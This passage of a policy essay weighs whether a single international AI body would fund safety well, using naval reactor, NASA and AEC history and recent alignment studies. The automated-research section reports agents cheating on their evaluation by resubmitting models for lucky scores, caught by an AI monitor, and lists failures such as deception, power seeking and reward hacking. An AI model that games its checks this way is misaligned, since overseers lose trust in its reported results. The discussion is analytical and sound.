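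Congress's remedy for the AEC was to separate promotion from regulation, but Naval Reactors sets and enforces its own safety standards. Its *Occupational Safety, Health, and Occupational Medicine Report* (2026) still lists the programme's own authority over occupational safety.

Naval Reactors differed in other ways too. Rickover led it for over 30 years, and his successors serve eight-year terms, so a director is likely to still be in office when early mistakes come to light. Naval Reactors is also responsible for each reactor from design to disposal, so it cannot blame an operator for a bad design. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2007) reviewed the principles that Rickover set out after Three Mile Island and listed technical competence first.

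The Navy also needed safety to do its job. Its crews slept a few metres from the reactor, and one serious accident could have closed foreign harbours to every American nuclear ship. Rickover gave up performance for reliability when he had to. His second submarine had a reactor cooled by liquid sodium, which promised greater efficiency. The reactor leaked, and he replaced it with the water-cooled type that the Navy has used ever since.

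An AI body could copy the naval reactor programme's long terms of office and its responsibility for a system's whole life. The Navy's caution about new designs would be harder to copy, because members would probably be paying for the most capable AI possible. Each new AI model may also have abilities that nobody has dealt with before, whereas a new naval reactor does much the same job as the previous one.

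Naval Reactors treats safety as part of every engineer's job and doesn't budget for it separately, so how well it funds safety is hard to judge. The programme's performance measures include safely steaming about two million miles, according to a White House assessment. This suggests that managers get credit for safety, but it doesn't show what share of resources goes to it.

The record also covers less than it seems to. In 1963 the submarine Thresher sank with 129 people aboard, probably after a pipe joint failed and seawater forced the reactor to shut down, leaving too little power to reach the surface. The Navy then created SUBSAFE, a separate programme to certify that submarines can keep water out and recover from flooding. Sullivan (2003), a rear admiral who oversaw the programme's technical requirements, told Congress that the Navy had lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and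 1963 and one since, which SUBSAFE had not certified.

NASA was studying these naval programmes when Columbia was lost, and the NASA/Navy Benchmarking Exchange's *NNBE Progress Report* (2003) set out practices that NASA might adopt. But the methods had already failed to transfer once. Shaw had worked for Rickover, and the quality standards that stalled LOFT were Rickover's. Those standards made sense for a reactor that a crew's lives would depend on for years, but much less for an experiment that engineers meant to destroy in the desert. Rickover's approach is very good at preventing failures that engineers already understand. A body that applied it to AI could become excellent at running reliable systems while giving too few resources to research on new ways they might fail.

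### Accidents and the choice of cases

These programmes are not a fair sample. NASA's neglect of its safety staff came to light because two shuttles were lost, and a well-funded programme with no accident seldom gets an official inquiry. Suppose there are 20 national programmes without a domestic competitor. Fifteen fund safety well and each have a 10 per cent chance of a disaster, while five neglect it and each have a 60 per cent chance. On average, 1.5 of the first group and 3 of the second will have a disaster. Two-thirds of the inquiries will find neglect, even though only a quarter of the programmes neglected safety. Investigators who know that a disaster happened may also judge earlier decisions too harshly.

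Including Naval Reactors introduces the opposite bias, because people study it for its success. All of these programmes were also American, whereas several governments would oversee the managers of an international body.

The cases therefore can't show how often a single developer neglects safety, but they show that having no domestic competitor is not enough to make premise 4 true. NASA in the 1990s comes closest to having no serious rival, and it cut the shuttle's workforce by 40 per cent. Congress gave the AEC money for a safety experiment, but the AEC didn't spend it. In both cases the people who controlled the budget put other goals first, and safety staff had no money of their own.

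Most of the reforms followed deaths, at Los Alamos, NASA and in the submarine fleet. The AEC changed course without waiting for a meltdown, because a modest experiment revealed the problem and a public hearing let outsiders question the experts. An AI body that had to avoid even one catastrophe would need to learn as the AEC did, by funding research that might embarrass it and releasing the results.

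## Whether more resources would make AI safer

Premise 5, that extra spending would make AI safer, holds only if safety research is short of something that resources can supply. Gan's model assumes a rate at which chips and time produce safety knowledge. Nobody has measured that rate, but there is some evidence about what limits researchers.

### What safety research is short of

The shortage of experienced people is probably the tightest limit on safety research. In late 2025 MATS Research, which trains people to work on AI safety, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. They described many talented beginners but too few senior researchers to supervise them, even where there was money to hire. These are impressions rather than a count. Suppose 100 senior researchers can each supervise four beginners. A body that could afford 800 beginners could properly train only 400,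 and merging the laboratories would not add senior researchers.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic make a similar complaint in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, writing that they have far more exciting research directions than people to work on them. But researchers can have many directions without knowing that any of them will work. Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 461* that members of the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team had helped to found a non-profit, Sequent, because they think alignment is "not on track". Sequent will pursue several lines of research that they consider under-resourced. If progress depends on an idea that nobody has had, as the comparison with alchemists implies, a larger budget will pay for more attempts but will not guarantee that any succeeds.

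Computing power is easier to buy, and researchers outside the companies have very little of it. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four graphics processors at a time, and 85 per cent had no budget for cloud computing. According to the AI Security Institute, the Alignment Project has grown from £15 million to £27 million and chosen its first 60 grantees. It can also offer them cloud computing. Anthropic spends more than £27 million a day on computing power, so a single body could help many outside researchers at little cost.

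More chips are of limited use to researchers who can't study the most advanced models. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) warns that researchers without industrial-scale computing may be unable to reproduce or challenge companies' claims about their systems. MATS Research says some safety work can't be studied outside those companies. An engineer who puts a safety method into a product, for example, has to ensure the method doesn't make the model worse at coding or following instructions. A single body could change its rules to give outsiders access, but a government could also require separate companies to give them access.

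Time can also limit research, because some experiments have to run one after another. A team can fit up to 96 consecutive 30-minute training runs into two days, but only 73 five-day runs into a year, however many chips it has.

### Using computing power in place of researchers

If AI could do safety research, a body with plenty of chips would need fewer scarce people. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested this with agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The agents tried to reduce ten failures:

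- sycophancy, or giving in to a user's false belief
- deception
- hallucination, here meaning claims that a given source does not support
- concealing uncertainty
- social bias
- privacy violations
- power seeking
- compliance with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards
- prompt injection, or obeying instructions hidden in the data a model is processing
- reward hacking, or exploiting a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants.

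For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, and an AI monitor checked its code for banned shortcuts. The agent then trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the model on three to five safety tests and rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. The agents shared their results and tried again.

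A method's score on each test was the fraction of the gap it closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. Chen and colleagues combined the scores with a geometric mean, which penalises uneven results. A method that closed 90 per cent of the gap on one test and 10 per cent on another would score √(0.9 × 0.1) = 30 per cent overall, rather than the ordinary average of 50 per cent.

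The agents made progress on all ten failures. Their top methods also beat the untrained models on tests the agents had never seen, and selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each on proposals and produced 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. According to Anthropic, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap on deception, while the researchers closed 20 per cent.

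Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas. They also caution that researchers at leading companies might have done better with more time and resources. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so luck inflates it. Suppose every method really closed 20 per cent of the gap, and chance typically moved the measured score by 5 points. The best of 150 methods would then score about 33 per cent, and the best of four about 25. Luck on that scale couldn't explain the result for deception, but being able to revise ideas might explain much of it.

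The agents still cost far less per hour than the researchers. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers were paid $150 an hour. Five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost $960, less than the $1,200 for one researcher's eight hours. The $960 excludes the chips that trained and tested the small models. Agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own. A body could therefore probably use spare computing power to produce useful safety results on failures that people can already define and measure, even if it couldn't hire more researchers.

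People had still chosen the failures and assembled the tests. Chen and colleagues warn that agents have no goal to work toward when a failure is too new or rare for anyone to have built a test for it. They also didn't check whether the improvements last through lengthy further training on other tasks, which is how companies make models more capable.

The monitors caught 39 cases of cheating among 1,601 methods. In most of them, an agent resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance. None of these cases became a reported result, but the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

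### Research that is hard to check

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that the most important alignment research lacks clear tests. Researchers can't safely test whether a powerful AI would cause a catastrophe by giving it the chance. They have to study substitutes, such as honesty tests or weaker models, and judge what the results imply about the real system. Humans can make consistent errors in these judgements.

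On this view, automated research could produce a convincing but false conclusion that a system is safe, even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. Developers train agents partly on human approval, so the errors that remain tend to be the ones that reviewers miss. In most sciences, later experiments expose such errors, but with a dangerous AI system the first clear sign of a mistake might be a catastrophe.

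Bowkis and colleagues present an argument but do not measure how often this would happen. Their argument still seriously limits what the August study can show, because that study chose problems whose results are easy to score. A body could spend heavily on automated research and reduce dozens of familiar failures without learning whether its next system would hide its aims.

Some forecasters expect most alignment work to take place in a critical period of six to 12 months, when AI is capable enough to do it. If they are right, a body might do best to save its chips for that period. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper, disputes that alignment research will speed up as models improve. If that paper is right, a body that waited could reach the dangerous period with its hardest problems unsolved. Starting early and keeping the option to slow down is safer, since it doesn't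 depend on which forecast is correct.

### Working together and checking each other

Pooling could help even if the safety budget stayed the same, because researchers would see each other's results. In a small test of this, Chen and colleagues removed the forum where agents working on sycophancy shared their findings, and the score fell from 23.3 to 17.1 per cent. They ran each version once, so the result is only suggestive. Companies could also share safety findings without merging, but they may hold back any that would help a rival build better products.

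Shared records of incidents could be more valuable, especially for rare failures. Suppose a failure occurs on average once in 100,000 test runs, and five companies each do 100,000 runs. Each company has a 37 per cent chance of never seeing the failure, but their combined records have a better than 99 per cent chance of containing it. Chen and colleagues suggest that AI could turn a few examples of a new failure into a full test, which would give automated researchers a goal to work towards. A law requiring companies to report incidents would supply many of the same examples without a merger.

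A merger would do more to bring safety specialists to the most advanced system. According to MATS Research, many of the jobs that involve building safety methods into products go to a company's existing engineers, who already know its systems. Specialists joining from other companies would need time to learn the body's code, but they could then all work on its most advanced model. Brundage would consider dividing the body's technical secrets among its teams, so that one defector could not take everything. That would protect the body's lead but restrict the sharing that makes pooling useful.

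Putting everyone on the same system would also mean fewer independent checks. When OpenAI gave £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, it said outside researchers should do "uncorrelated" work because nobody knows which approaches will last. Automated researchers may be especially likely to use similar methods. In the August study, 98 per cent of the methods for sycophancy relied on the same basic technique.

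If three safety tests each miss a dangerous model 10 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, all three will miss it in one case in 1,000. But if the tests share an assumption that is wrong 5 per cent of the time, and they all fail when it is wrong, the chance that all three miss the model is at least 5 per cent, or 50 times higher. Adding more tests based on the same assumption would barely reduce that chance.

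A single body could preserve some independence by paying for several teams that use different methods and models. Like a separate safety organisation, those teams would need their own money and guaranteed access to the models. They would also still lack a competitor's commercial reason to look for faults.

### When a better safety score just means a more capable model

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, devised the check that Kapelko would apply to safety grants. They gave each of 26 chat models a single capability score based on 12 tests of general ability, then compared the models' ranking on that score with their ranking on each safety test. The correlation can range from 100 per cent, when the two rankings are identical, to −100 per cent, when one is the exact reverse of the other.

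| What the safety test rewards | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|
| Recognising everyday ethical considerations | 82% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| Giving answers that people prefer | 79% |
| Resisting human-written jailbreaks | −31% |
| Not echoing the user's preferred answer | −67% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

Scores on around half of the tests closely tracked general ability. A company could improve its scores in the first three rows by training a larger model, without spending anything on safety research. The last two rows show dangers that grew as models became more capable.

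The choice of measure can decide whether work looks like safety research. A model is well calibrated if the answers it gives with 90 per cent confidence are right 90 per cent of the time. One common measure, the Brier score, combines calibration with accuracy, and lower is better. In a simplified version, a model that is always 90 per cent confident and right 90 per cent of the time scores 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, while one that is always 60 per cent confident and right 60 per cent of the time scores 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the more accurate model gets the better score. Ren and colleagues found that a measure of calibration error alone barely correlated with ability.

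A high correlation does not prove that a safety method is useless. The study compared different models, whereas a researcher can improve one model without changing its size or general training, as Chen and colleagues did. Ren and colleagues accept this distinction but observe that people often ignore it once a test becomes popular.

Later work suggests the problem is wider. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared 53 models on 56 tests. Safety tests meant to measure the same thing often ranked the models differently. Scores on a widely used test of social bias correlated more closely with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests, yet that test is often the only bias result companies report for new models.

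Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined tests for AI agents. In one test, a model judges whether each of 571 records contains unsafe behaviour, and 52.7 per cent do. A model that always answered "unsafe" would catch every unsafe record and be right 52.7 per cent of the time. The test's main score combines these two rates as 2 × 0.527/(1 + 0.527) = 0.69. That is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models tested, although those five could tell safe from unsafe records to some extent.

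In the same study, Wang and colleagues found an apparent trade-off between two kinds of safety across seven models, with a correlation of −0.64, but the correlation was 0.02 across 18 models. The table's weaker correlations come from only 26 models and may also change as more are added.

Better tests alone would not separate safety from capability. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that GPT-5 may count as less safe than the much older GPT-2 because it can help with weapon design, while GPT-2 was too weak to be much use to an attacker. A body that judged its safety programme by benchmark scores could therefore fund capability research even if nobody deliberately relabelled a project. It would do better to ask whether a project reduces a danger that a larger model would still have.

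### Where preparedness research should be done

Preparedness research has different bottlenecks, because much of it concerns hospitals, power networks and public agencies. In a small number of interviews, MATS Research heard that many technically strong candidates for policy jobs don't know which agencies exist or how governments make decisions, and that people learn much of this only by working in government. This limited evidence suggests that an AI laboratory is a poor place to plan a national emergency response.

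The body would be well placed to assess threats, which is one part of the work. It would have the most advanced models before anyone else, so it could test whether they helped an amateur grow a dangerous virus or find flaws in hospital software. It could then warn health and cyber defence agencies before releasing a model. Leaving this work to outsiders would delay it by months unless they had the same early access.

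Public agencies should do most of the rest. A health agency can run a vaccination exercise and change its plans afterwards, while an AI body can only recommend that it do so. Hospitals will also need defences against older models and against developers outside the body. The body's managers might give these defences little attention because they are focused on their own next system.

The body's managers would also have a conflict of interest. If a study found that hospitals needed three more years to prepare, the managers would have to delay their work or explain why they were ignoring the finding. They might therefore prefer to fund studies that were unlikely to reach that conclusion.

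The members could reasonably require the body to provide the money, since its work would create part of the danger, but send it to public agencies that the body's managers did not control. Some should go to countries outside the body, because a virus would spread beyond the members' borders. The payments would also have to start early, because an agency that needs three years to build a vaccine stockpile could do little with a warning that came only a year before a dangerous model.
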